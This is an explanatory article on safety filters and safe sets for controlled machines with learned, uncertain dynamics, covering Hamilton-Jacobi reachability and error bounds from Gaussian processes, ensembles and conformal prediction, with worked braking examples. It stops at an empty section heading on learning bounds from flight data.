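# Safe Sets and Safety Filters Built on Uncertain Learned Dynamics

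## What are a failure set, a safe set and a safety filter?

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it controls, and checks every action the controller proposes. If an action could bring the machine to a state where nothing can prevent a specified failure, such as a collision, the filter substitutes a different action. Otherwise it lets the action through unchanged. The controller may be a conventional autopilot, a neural network or a person. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes a filter that corrects a human pilot's commands to a racing drone flying at 100 km/h to keep it inside a permitted area.

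A safety filter needs a model to predict what an action will do before the machine takes it. Engineers traditionally derive such models from physics, which Wabersich and colleagues count among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. Learning the model from recorded data can save much of that work. But a learned model is wrong by some amount almost everywhere, and a filter that treats its predictions as exact will sometimes act too late. Engineers usually address this with an error bound, which is a set around each prediction that should contain the true behaviour with a stated probability. The filter then has to allow for the worst case inside that set.

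### The system and its errors

The mathematics starts from a controlled dynamical system. Such a system has a state x, a list of numbers (position, speed, heading and so on) that suffices to predict what happens next, and an action u that the controller can choose at each moment. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a survey that puts many kinds of filter into one framework, write the next state as

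x′ = f(x, u, d)

where f is the model and d, the disturbance, stands for whatever the model leaves out. That includes wind and worn motors, and it includes plain modelling error. The error bound is the set D of values that d may take.

Some error is hard to avoid even when the physics is well understood. Two cars of the same type obey the same equations, but Wabersich and colleagues point out that their parameters differ because of manufacturing tolerances, wear and replacement parts. One can always choose D large enough to contain the real error. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme case, a model in which the next state is simply d and d can be anything. No observation could contradict that model, but it is useless for control because the next state might always be a crash, so no state would count as safe. D therefore has to contain the real error and still be small enough for the machine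 to operate.

### Failing now and failing later

The failure set, F, is the set of states that the designer decides the system must never enter. Hsu and colleagues mention a car leaving the highway and a robotic prosthesis forcing its user's joint past its range of motion. The set can also depend on quantities other than position, such as speed. In the running example of *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a small vehicle driving round a race track fails if it leaves the track or if its speed falls below 0.1 m/s or rises above 1.5 m/s.

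A margin function l(x) turns the failure set into a number: negative inside the set, positive outside it. The usual choice is the distance to the nearest failure. (Papers disagree about the sign. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, use a cost that is positive in failure, so their inequalities run the other way.)

Keeping l(x) positive now is not enough, because actions that break no rule now can steer a system into states where catastrophe is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road afterward, but it may have no way to stay there.

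In another of their examples, a motor balances a pendulum upright. The pendulum weighs 2 kg and is 1 m long, the motor can deliver at most 3 newton-metres of torque, and the designer counts any tilt beyond 0.3 radians as failure. With gravity at 10 m/s², the pendulum's weight pulls it over with a torque of 20 times the sine of the tilt, which exceeds the motor's limit once the tilt passes about 0.15 radians. So a pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is outside the failure set but will fall whatever the motor does.

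The safe set is the set of states from which some control policy can avoid the failure set. The tilted pendulum is in neither set, since it has not yet failed but no control policy can keep it from failing. States like this are why a filter is needed, because an alarm that sounds when the system enters the failure set is too late to help.

A second function, the safety value function V(x), is the lowest margin the system will reach from state x onwards under the best possible avoidance. Failure is unavoidable if V(x) is negative and avoidable if it is zero or positive. V(x) can never exceed l(x), because the lowest margin from x onwards cannot be higher than the margin at x.

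Strictly, this describes the largest safe set. Control theorists also call a smaller set safe if it lies outside F and some policy can keep the system inside it forever, a property called controlled invariance. Small safe sets are easy to find. For a robot in a room with fixed furniture, the set of motionless positions that touch nothing is safe if the robot never moves, though Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not accept such a robot. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not establish a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. Most of the technical effort goes into finding a safe set large enough to be useful.

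### A car and a wall

A car is driving straight at a wall at 8 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s². The state is the car's distance from the wall and its speed. The failure set contains every state in which the bumper has passed the face of the wall, and the margin is the distance. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 64/8 = 8 m, so at this speed V is the distance minus 8 m. If the car is 10 m from the wall, it can stop with 2 m to spare. At 7 m it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't avoid hitting it.

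Now suppose that engineers learned the figure of 4 m/s² from data and that it may be wrong by up to 2 m/s². The true figure could be as low as 2 m/s², in which case the car needs 64/4 = 16 m to stop. A filter that must hold for every value in the bound must require 16 m, even if the brakes are good. If further test drives cut the possible error to 0.5 m/s², the worst case is 3.5 m/s² and the distance falls to 64/7, or about 9.1 m.

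| Braking model | Weakest braking in the bound | Distance needed from 8 m/s | V at 10 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s², exact | 4 m/s² | 8 m | 2 m |
| 4 m/s², error up to 0.5 | 3.5 m/s² | about 9.1 m | about 0.9 m |
| 4 m/s², error up to 2 | 2 m/s² | 16 m | −6 m |

The margin at 10 m is 10 m in every row. Raising the error bound doesn't change the failure set, but it shrinks the safe set, and each further increase shrinks it more. With an error of 4 m/s², the brakes have no effect in the worst case, so no distance is enough to stop. The safe set also shrinks with speed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues plot it for their race-track vehicle at several speeds, and it shrinks away from the edges of the track as the vehicle goes faster, because stopping or turning away takes more room.

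If the car drives away from the wall instead, the lowest margin it will ever reach is its current one, whatever its brakes are like. The model is as wrong as before, but its error doesn't affect that lowest margin.

In general, the effect of a model error depends on the slope of V. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn a model with an interval of possible error for each component. At every state, they use the slope of V to determine which end of each interval lowers V, and they assume that end. For the car approaching the wall, extra speed lowers V, so the calculation uses the weakest braking in the interval. For the car driving away, V does not depend on speed, so the slope in that direction is zero and the braking error has no effect.

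So these methods count uncertainty only where it could lead to the specified failure. Nobody has to learn an accurate model of everything, and more data enlarge the safe set only where uncertainty had restricted it. But the protection depends heavily on which failures the designer specifies. Suppose a cyclist is riding in front of the car as it drives away from the wall. If the failure set contains only the wall, the braking error still has no effect on the calculation, although it may now determine whether the car hits her.

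### How the filter works

A filter works with two policies. The task policy pursues the goal and may know nothing about safety. The fallback policy exists only to avoid failure; for the car, it is full braking. Hsu and colleagues describe every filter as a fallback policy joined to a monitor, which tests the proposed action, and an intervention scheme, which determines what happens when the test fails. The simplest scheme is a switch. Write u for the action that the task policy proposes and π(x) for the fallback action:

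- if V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every error d in D, apply u;
- otherwise, apply π(x).

The filter tests the state that the proposed action would lead to. Suppose the car starts 20 m from the wall, the task policy is set to hold 8 m/s, and the filter checks ten times a second, so the car travels 0.8 m between checks. With an error bound of 2 m/s², the filter allows the proposed action until the car is 16 m from the wall. Another step at that speed would leave 15.2 m, less than the 16 m the car needs to stop in the worst case, so the filter brakes. A filter that treated the braking rate of 4 m/s² as exact would not brake until the car was 8 m away. If the true rate were 2 m/s², the car would then hit the wall at about 5.7 m/s.

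The proof that the rule works is by induction. Suppose the car is in the safe set. If the test passes, the next state is also in the safe set for every error in the bound. If the test fails, the fallback policy keeps the car in the safe set, by the definition of the set. Either way, the same reasoning applies at the next step. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version that covers many different designs, and they observe that a filter may never use its fallback, though it always keeps the fallback available.

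The proof holds for any task policy, even one that is poor, half-trained or adversarial. Engineers can therefore design one filter for a machine and then change the task freely, and a learning algorithm can experiment while the filter keeps it from wrecking the hardware. A filter that uses the largest safe set is also as permissive as possible, because it overrides only actions that could immediately take the system out of that set.

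In practice, the switch can make the filter apply and release the brakes repeatedly, as the car example shows. Suppose the filter allows for braking as weak as 2 m/s², but the brakes deliver 4 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, the car is 15.2 m from the wall and moving at 7.6 m/s. Even in the worst case, it needs only 14.4 m to stop, so the filter releases the brakes. A tenth of a second later, the filter has to apply them again. Hsu and colleagues warn of this chatter near the boundary of the safe set whenever a task policy keeps moving the system towards that boundary, and much work on filters aims to make interventions smoother.

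The proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set and that the real error stays within the bound. In Wang, Borquez and Bansal's result, the computed set lies inside the true safe set if the true dynamics differ from the learned model by no more than the bound at every state. If the bound is too small somewhere, the result no longer holds. Hsu and colleagues describe such a guarantee as a claim that a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure under stated conditions. They reject the common complaint that these guarantees promise "absolute safety".

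Guarantees can also be robust or probabilistic. A robust guarantee holds for every error in D. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the system avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, so there can still be a small chance of failure even when all the assumptions are true. Hsu and colleagues think that may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are warier of it in driving, where the worst events tend to be rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

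### Three ways to find a safe set

We found V for the car with one line of algebra. For most machines, nobody can write down a formula for V, so three families of methods find a safe set in other ways.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes V numerically across the whole state space and so approximates the largest safe set. A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative on a chosen set, which is often smaller. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the set's boundary. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that falls along the system's trajectories, so a system that starts below a given level stays below it. The region below that level is a safe set if it doesn't overlap the failure set.

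All three methods need a model of the dynamics, an error bound and a failure set F, but they use F differently. Reachability starts with F, expressed as a margin function, and computes V from it. With barrier functions, the designer has to find an h whose set avoids F, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that there is no universal recipe for this. Lyapunov methods were made to prove that a system settles at a resting point, and they use F only to rule out levels that are too high. Hsu and colleagues caution that neither stability nor safety implies the other.

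Wabersich and colleagues tested all three filters on the pendulum, against a task policy that for six seconds swung between full torque one way and full torque the other. Every filter kept the pendulum within its limits. The Lyapunov filter had a small safe set, and its motor commands chattered badly. The reachability filter took about a minute to compute on a laptop, but it had a much larger safe set and intervened less often. The barrier function filter removed the chatter, but its safe set was notably smaller than the reachability filter's. They also computed an ideal filter that knew the task policy's whole future. It intervened only during roughly the first two seconds, which a filter that sees one proposal at a time could not have done.

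The designers knew the pendulum's equations exactly in these trials, so D contained only zero. If they had used a learned model instead, each of the three filters would have needed a bound on the model's error, and its guarantee would have been only as reliable as that bound.

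## How can a learned model come with a trustworthy error bound?

The example of the car and the wall assumed that the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s², with an error of at most 2 m/s². Engineers who learn a model from data have to work out such an error bound themselves, and it has to cover speeds and conditions they never tested. Data alone can't supply it, since the brakes could in principle do anything between two test speeds. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, note that safe learning is impossible in general without further assumptions. Every method below adds an assumption about either the system or where the data came from, and its bound can fail if that assumption is false.

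### Gaussian process regression

Much of the theory uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Suppose the engineers keep 4 m/s² as their starting model and learn a correction f(v) to add to it at each speed v. They first choose a kernel, a formula for how closely the corrections at two speeds are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(v, v′) = exp(−(v − v′)² / 2ℓ²)

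The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the corrections at two speeds fades as the speeds get further apart. With ℓ = 4 m/s, the correlation is 0.61 for speeds 4 m/s apart and 0.01 for speeds 12 m/s apart. The model's distribution before any test, called the prior, has a mean correction of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² at every speed.

The engineers then measure the correction at n speeds and collect the results in a list y. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has this mean and variance at speed v:

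μ(v) = k(v)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(v) = k(v, v) − k(v)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(v)

K is the table of kernel values between every pair of test speeds, and k(v) lists the kernel values between v and each test speed. λ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the part the measurements account for.

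With one test, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose the car brakes at 3.2 m/s² from 8 m/s, so y = −0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so λ = 0.04. At 8 m/s, the mean correction is −0.8/1.04 = −0.77 and the variance is 1 − 1/1.04 = 0.038, so the standard deviation is 0.20. At 4 m/s, the kernel value is 0.61, so the mean shrinks to −0.47 and the standard deviation rises to 0.80. A second test, at 4 m/s, gives −0.4.

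| Speed | Mean and standard deviation after one test (8 m/s) | After two tests (8 and 4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | −0.77, 0.20 | −0.77, 0.19 |
| 6 m/s | −0.68, 0.50 | −0.64, 0.23 |
| 4 m/s | −0.47, 0.80 | −0.40, 0.19 |
| 0 m/s | −0.10, 0.99 | −0.05, 0.76 |
| 20 m/s | −0.01, 1.00 | −0.01, 1.00 |

The standard deviation is small near the tests and large far from them, as a filter needs. But for a fixed kernel and noise level, it depends only on where the engineers tested, because the measured results y do not appear in the formula for σ². If the second test had given −3 instead of −0.4, a result that fits the model very badly, every standard deviation in the table would be the same. The engineers therefore can't use σ to detect results that contradict the kernel.

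The formula also separates two sorts of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and σ measures it. A hundred tests at 8 m/s would cut σ there to 0.02. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, and more data can't reduce it. If the noise of 0.2 m/s² is only in the sensor, a filter can ignore it once the engineers know f. If the brakes themselves vary that much from one stop to the next, the error set D has to allow for this variation on top of any bound on f.

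### From one state to every state

Engineers often use two standard deviations either side of the mean as an error bound. If the Gaussian process is right, the true correction at any one speed lies in that band with a probability of about 95%. The probability that it lies in the band at every speed is lower. If a model made 100 unrelated predictions, each with a 95% band, all 100 bands would contain the truth less than 1% of the time. Predictions at neighbouring speeds are related, so the probability drops less than in this example.

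A safety filter needs the bound everywhere at once. A car that stops from 8 m/s passes through every speed down to zero, and the safety value function depends on the braking at all of them. A single miss can also break the filter's induction proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require a uniform bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error must satisfy

|f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(x, u)

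for all states x, all actions u and all numbers of measurements n. (For a state with several components, they add up the errors and the standard deviations.) The last condition matters because the model changes as data arrive, and a bound that fails after the fortieth update is no use to a machine that is still running. Their safety argument does not need a Gaussian process. Any model will do if it has a confidence multiplier β for which the statement is true.

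The simplest way to get such a β is to add up the chances of failure. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, start from the fact that a normally distributed value falls more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). For N states, the chance of a miss at any of them is at most N times that. Setting the total to δ gives

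β = √(2 ln(N/δ))

With δ = 0.05, this gives a multiplier of 4.9 for 10,000 states and 5.8 for a million. Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier as √β, but here β multiplies σ directly. To cover all future updates as well, they give each successive update a smaller share of δ. At the hundredth update, the multiplier for 10,000 states is about 6.6. A uniform bound is therefore roughly two or three times the usual width, and a finer grid widens it only slightly.

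States vary continuously, so no finite grid contains them all. Srinivas and colleagues cover the states between grid points by assuming that functions drawn from the Gaussian process are unlikely to have very steep slopes. The squared exponential kernel satisfies this assumption, but some rougher kernels do not.

### Two kinds of uniform bound

The calculation above is Bayesian, meaning that it treats the true dynamics as a random draw from the prior. If a huge fleet of cars had braking corrections drawn from the engineers' Gaussian process, and each car were tested in the same way, the bound would hold at every speed for at least 1 − δ of the cars. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind over a continuous set of states and actions, with multipliers of 5.5 to 8.0 in a simulated test. Given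 the data, the probability ranges over the functions that the posterior allows.

But the engineers have one car, and its brakes were not drawn from a distribution. A frequentist bound treats f as fixed and unknown, so the only randomness is in the measurement noise. If the engineers repeated the whole test programme many times on the same car, the bound would hold at every speed in at least 1 − δ of the repetitions. This guarantee suits safety better because it applies to the car being tested, even if that car is unusual. However, the engineers must know in advance how complicated f can be.

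The measure of complexity is the norm of f in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of such sums. Functions that change quickly relative to the length-scale need large weights of opposite sign, which gives them a large norm. For the squared exponential kernel, the size of f never exceeds its norm, and the difference between f(v) and f(v′) never exceeds the norm times √(2 − 2k(v, v′)). With ℓ = 4 m/s, the second inequality means that a correction that swings from +1 to −1 between 8 and 9 m/s must have a norm of at least 8, while one that stays near 1 over the same interval can have a norm of about 1.

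Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, assume that the norm of f is at most B and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. They prove that the uniform bound then holds with

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where γ, the maximum information gain, is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function, wherever the engineers had taken them. The two terms cover two sources of error. Even with perfect measurements, the mean can miss whatever f does between them, and this error is at most Bσ. Noise pulls the mean off course, and the second term limits how far.

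An earlier frequentist bound from Srinivas and colleagues had much larger constants. For 100 measurements, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, it gives a multiplier above 800. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives B plus about 4.2R for the same γ. That is small enough to be useful, but γ is hard to calculate. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity that engineers can compute from the test points they actually used. For λ below 1, the version that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give is

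β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

For the two braking tests, with R = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and an assumed B of 2, β is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. The bound at 8 m/s is then ±1.06 m/s², compared with ±0.39 for the usual two standard deviations. At standstill it is ±4.2, which is useless because a function with a norm of 2 can't exceed 2 in magnitude. Two tests are too few, but after a hundred tests at 8 m/s, β has risen only to 5.7 while σ has fallen to 0.02, so the bound there is ±0.11.

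In the 2021 experiments, where the researchers knew the true norm, β was between 4.2 and 5.0 for δ from 0.1 down to 0.0001. They ran 10,000 trials for each of 50 functions, with 50 noisy measurements per trial. The bound contained the whole function every time, so it was still wider than necessary. They also tested the method on a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction force. The controller's initial bounds on the force were −7 and 7. With a bound learned from 100 measurements, the controller could use a much larger part of the permitted region, and its guarantees held with probability 99.9%.

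Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist bound is a special case of the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from the prior has an infinite norm with probability one, because it is too rough to belong to the kernel's function space. So if the Bayesian assumption holds exactly, no finite B satisfies the frequentist assumption.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Many engineers have picked a constant for β instead of computing it from the formula. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list published systems that set β to 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 datasets for each. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function, which an engineer doesn't know.

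The same group then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only settings whose predicted performance, at the lower end of the error bound, clears a safety threshold. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. Nobody could have tuned β beforehand, because finding out that a value is too small requires trying an unsafe setting.

Even the proper formula can give an unreliable bound if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length-scale of 0.5, so the model assumed the functions were smoother than they were. With δ = 0.01, the bound should fail in at most 1% of datasets for every function. It failed more often than that for 6 of the 50 functions, and with δ = 0.0001 the failure rate was too high for 13. The computed multipliers did not reveal the problem, since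 they were slightly smaller than with the correct kernel. The problem also did not appear at all when the researchers used a common method of generating random test functions, so success in simulation may only reflect the choice of test functions.

When the mistake was reversed, with a true length-scale of 0.5 and a model length-scale of 0.2, the bound held in every trial. The function space for a short length-scale contains every function in the space for a longer one, so the bound remains valid as long as B also limits the norm under the shorter length-scale. A short length-scale is therefore the safer choice when the true one is uncertain, although it makes the bound wider. Engineers usually fit the length-scale to the data instead. Fiedler and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly cover this, since it takes the kernel as given.

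They also derived a bound for a kernel that is wrong by up to a known amount. It contained every function in every trial, but its average width was about 95, while a function with a norm of 2, like the one they plot, never exceeds 2 in absolute value. They call this "some conservatism", which seems to understate the problem, because a filter could not use a bound that wide.

The norm bound B is a harder problem. A finite dataset can show that the norm is at least some value, but not that it is at most some value, because the function could always have a narrow spike between two test points. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that engineers can't currently derive a reliable B from the knowledge they normally have, and reports that an invalid B led to significant safety violations in simulation. The lack of a reliable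 B is a serious gap in the frequentist guarantee, because β is at least B and so every bound depends on B.

The noise level enters the formula twice, through the assumed variance λ and through R. Engineers may choose λ freely, but R must be a valid bound on the noise. If the noise in the two braking tests had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the second term would double and β would have to be 9.0 instead of 5.5.

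One remedy is to give up the norm for something engineers can estimate. LoSBO, the algorithm that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues propose, relies for its safety on a limit L on how fast f can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. A measurement yᵢ at speed vᵢ then guarantees that

f(v) ≥ yᵢ − E − L|v − vᵢ|

Suppose the braking correction changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, and the measurement noise is at most 0.3 m/s² in magnitude. The test at 4 m/s gave a correction of −0.4 m/s². Subtracting 0.3 for noise and 0.4 for the 2 m/s difference in speed shows that the correction at 6 m/s is at least −1.1 m/s², so the car brakes at 2.9 m/s² or more. This bound is not probabilistic. The Gaussian process still chooses which settings to test next, but a bad β can only lead to wasted tests.

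L may come from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from tests on the machine would defeat the purpose, because those tests have to be safe already. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L, known as a Lipschitz constant, is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The paper instead estimates the norm, erring on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Finite data alone can't cap the norm, so a guarantee of this sort has to assume something more about the function. Such an assumption is useful in practice if an engineer can check it more easily than B. For a machine with well-understood physics, a limit on the rate of change looks like the easiest of these assumptions to defend.

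### Ensembles

Gaussian processes require a lot of computation on large datasets, and they are hard to apply to inputs such as camera images. Engineers who use neural networks often train an ensemble instead, which is a set of networks with different random starting weights and sometimes different samples of the data. They use the average of the networks' outputs as the prediction and the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful, because they are all trained to fit the same points, but they often disagree far from the data, where nothing constrains them to agree.

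The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not bound their error, because no theorem connects the two. Suppose five networks, all trained on dry roads, predict braking of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 m/s² on a wet road where the true figure is 2.5. Their standard deviation is 0.07, so the error of 1.5 is about 21 standard deviations. The networks share the same training data and usually the same design, so they can all make the same mistake and agree closely on a wrong value.

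Engineers need a multiplier to turn an ensemble's spread into an error bound. No formula like Chowdhury and Gopalan's gives one for ensembles, but engineers can calibrate it by comparing the spread with the ensemble's errors on held-out data.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a way of doing this that works for any model. The engineers train the model on part of their data and hold the rest back. For each held-out case they calculate a score, such as the error divided by the ensemble's spread. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

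⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the position is greater than n, then q is infinite. A new score will be at most q with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 99 held-out scores and δ = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked (leaving ties aside). It exceeds q only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. If the 95th smallest ratio of error to spread is 3.2, the error bound is the prediction plus or minus 3.2 times the spread, and 3.2 serves as β.

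The argument assumes only that the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The argument makes no assumption about the function, the model or the shape of the errors.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use the method in a controller that plans from camera images with a learned world model, a network that predicts how observations change under actions. A second network predicts the shape of the likely error for each state and action. The researchers do not assume that this prediction is calibrated, so they use it only for the shape of the error bound and set the bound's size with the conformal threshold.

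The guarantee is weaker than a uniform bound in two ways. First, it holds only on average over the kinds of cases in the data. If 5% of the test stops were on ice, a 95% bound could fail on every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Second, it averages over the held-out sets that could have been drawn. For one particular set of 99 independent scores, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

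Second, the guarantee covers only one prediction at a time. To cover a plan of T steps, Nath and colleagues replace δ with δ/T. For ten steps and a total δ of 0.05, each step gets 0.005. The position is then 100 × 0.995, which rounds up to 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the bound is infinite. The engineers would need at least 199 scores. A filter that checks the car ten times a second makes 36,000 predictions in an hour, and covering them all with 95% probability by this method would require 719,999 held-out scores.

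### When the filter changes the data

A safety filter can break exchangeability. Suppose engineers collect their held-out data from a driver who brakes gently, so only 1% of the cases involve full braking. The model predicts full braking poorly because it has seen so little of it. A 95% bound can be wrong in all of those cases and still hold for 95% of the held-out data. But the filter's fallback policy is full braking, so whenever the filter intervenes, it relies on the model in the cases where the bound is wrong, and the 95% coverage measured on the gentle driver's data no longer applies.

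Collecting new data with the filter running doesn't fully solve this. The new scores give a new threshold, which changes when the filter intervenes, and so changes which states the car visits and the model's errors there. Nath and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that errors under their controller are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, they calibrate on varied, randomised runs and keep the planner inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. This stops the controller from going somewhere completely new, but the mix of states inside the region can still change, and exchangeability requires it to stay the same. Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold as new errors arrive, doesn't need the assumption, but its guarantee is weaker and covers only the long-run rate of misses.

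Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound does not have this problem. Their theorem allows the algorithm to choose each new test point based on all its earlier measurements, and the bound covers every state, however often the system visits it. A filter can therefore change the car's behaviour by any amount without invalidating the bound, provided that B and R are right and the brakes themselves stay the same. Engineers can use a conformal bound without knowing how complicated the brakes are, but they must know that the car will meet the same mix of situations with the filter as it did in the tests.

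## How does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability turn an error bound into a safe set?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safety value function V at every state, assuming the worst errors that the bound allows. The safe set is every state where V is zero or more. For the car driving at the wall, the error bound limits how far the real deceleration can be from the prediction at each speed. Whether the car can still stop depends on how these errors add up over the whole stop, which the computation of V takes into account.

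### Lengthening the horizon

Suppose for now that the model is exact. With u(·) for a whole sequence of actions, the formula for V is

V(x) = max over u(·) of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) ]

There are too many sequences to try them all, so the calculation starts with a horizon of zero seconds and lengthens it. Let V(x, τ) be the lowest margin within the next τ seconds under the best avoidance strategy. At τ = 0, this is the current margin. If a car is 10 m from the wall, approaching it at 8 m/s, and can brake at 4 m/s², then V(x, 0) is 10 m. In one second of full braking the car travels 6 m, so V(x, 1) is 4 m. In two seconds it travels 8 m and stops, so V(x, 2) is 2 m, and the value stays at 2 m for longer horizons.

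The horizon has to be long enough. A car 7 m from the wall still has 1 m left after a second of full braking, so it would count as safe with a one-second horizon, even though it hits the wall about 0.3 seconds later.

To lengthen the horizon by a short time, the calculation doesn't have to simulate the whole stop again. The lowest margin over the longer horizon is the smaller of the margin now and the lowest margin from wherever the system will be a moment later. The controller picks the action that makes the later margin as large as possible. As the time step shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

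0 = min{ l(x) − V, H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ }, starting from V(x, 0) = l(x)

H(x, p) = max over u of p · f(x, u)

In continuous time, f gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state. The slope ∇V lists how much V changes per unit of each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian H is the highest such rate that any action can achieve. ∂V/∂τ is the rate at which V changes as the horizon lengthens, and it is never positive because a longer horizon can't raise the lowest margin.

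The smaller of the two terms must be zero. The first term, l(x) − V, is zero where the current margin is the lowest the system will reach, as for a car driving away from the wall. Everywhere else the second term is zero, so V falls at the rate H as the horizon lengthens. Once V stops changing with τ, H is also zero in that region, so the best action can hold V steady but not raise it.

The car's formula passes this test. V is the distance minus v²/8, so at 8 m/s it changes at a rate of 1 m per metre of distance and −2 m per m/s of speed. Under full braking, the shrinking distance lowers V by 8 m each second and the falling speed raises it by 2 × 4 = 8 m, so V stays constant. At half braking, the falling speed raises V by only 4 m each second, so V falls by 4 m each second. The calculation also produces the fallback policy, because the fallback action at each state is the one that achieves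 H.

V can have corners, where it has no slope, for instance at states where a car could equally well swerve left or right around an obstacle. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker definition of a solution, called a viscosity solution, that still singles out the correct V.

### Model error as an opponent

To include model error, imagine an opponent who chooses the error d at every moment, anywhere inside the bound D(x), to drive V as low as possible. The Hamiltonian becomes

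H(x, p) = max over u of [ min over d in D(x) of p · f(x, u, d) ]

and the rest of the inequality stays the same. This is the Isaacs form, after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such pursuit games. The bound can be wide at some states and narrow at others. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let the opponent respond to the controller's current action but not foresee its later ones.

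With a braking error of up to 2 m/s², V for the car is the distance minus v²/4, and its slope with respect to speed is −4 at 8 m/s. Under full braking and the worst error, the terms again cancel, since −8 + 4 × 2 = 0. If the brakes actually deliver 4 m/s², V rises by 8 m each second, which is why the filter in the earlier example released the brakes after a tenth of a second.

The opponent may choose a different error each time the car passes through the same speed, whereas the real brakes have the same error each time. V is therefore a conservative estimate even when the error bound is no wider than necessary.

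In the car example, a larger error bound shrank the safe set. A larger bound cannot enlarge the safe set in any system, because a policy that avoids failure against every error in a large set also avoids it against every error in a smaller set inside it. So any state that is safe under the larger bound is also safe under the smaller one. The equation gives the same result, because taking the minimum over more errors can lower the Hamiltonian but never raise it, and a lower Hamiltonian gives a lower V.

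Fisac and colleagues also prove that the safety guarantee can hold even if the bound is wrong in some states. For any level α of zero or more, the fallback policy can keep the system in the set of states where V is at least α, because it can always stop V from falling. To leave this set, the system would have to cross the boundary where V equals α, so the bound only has to contain the true error along that boundary.

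Suppose loose gravel covers the last 2 m before the wall, and the brakes are weaker there than the bound allows. A filter that waits until V reaches zero may let a slow car roll onto the gravel, where the safety guarantee no longer holds. Every state with V = 3 is at least 3 m from the wall, so a filter that brakes at V = 3 keeps the car off the gravel, and the model's error there does no harm. However, engineers don't know in advance where the gravel is.

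### Learning the bound from flight data

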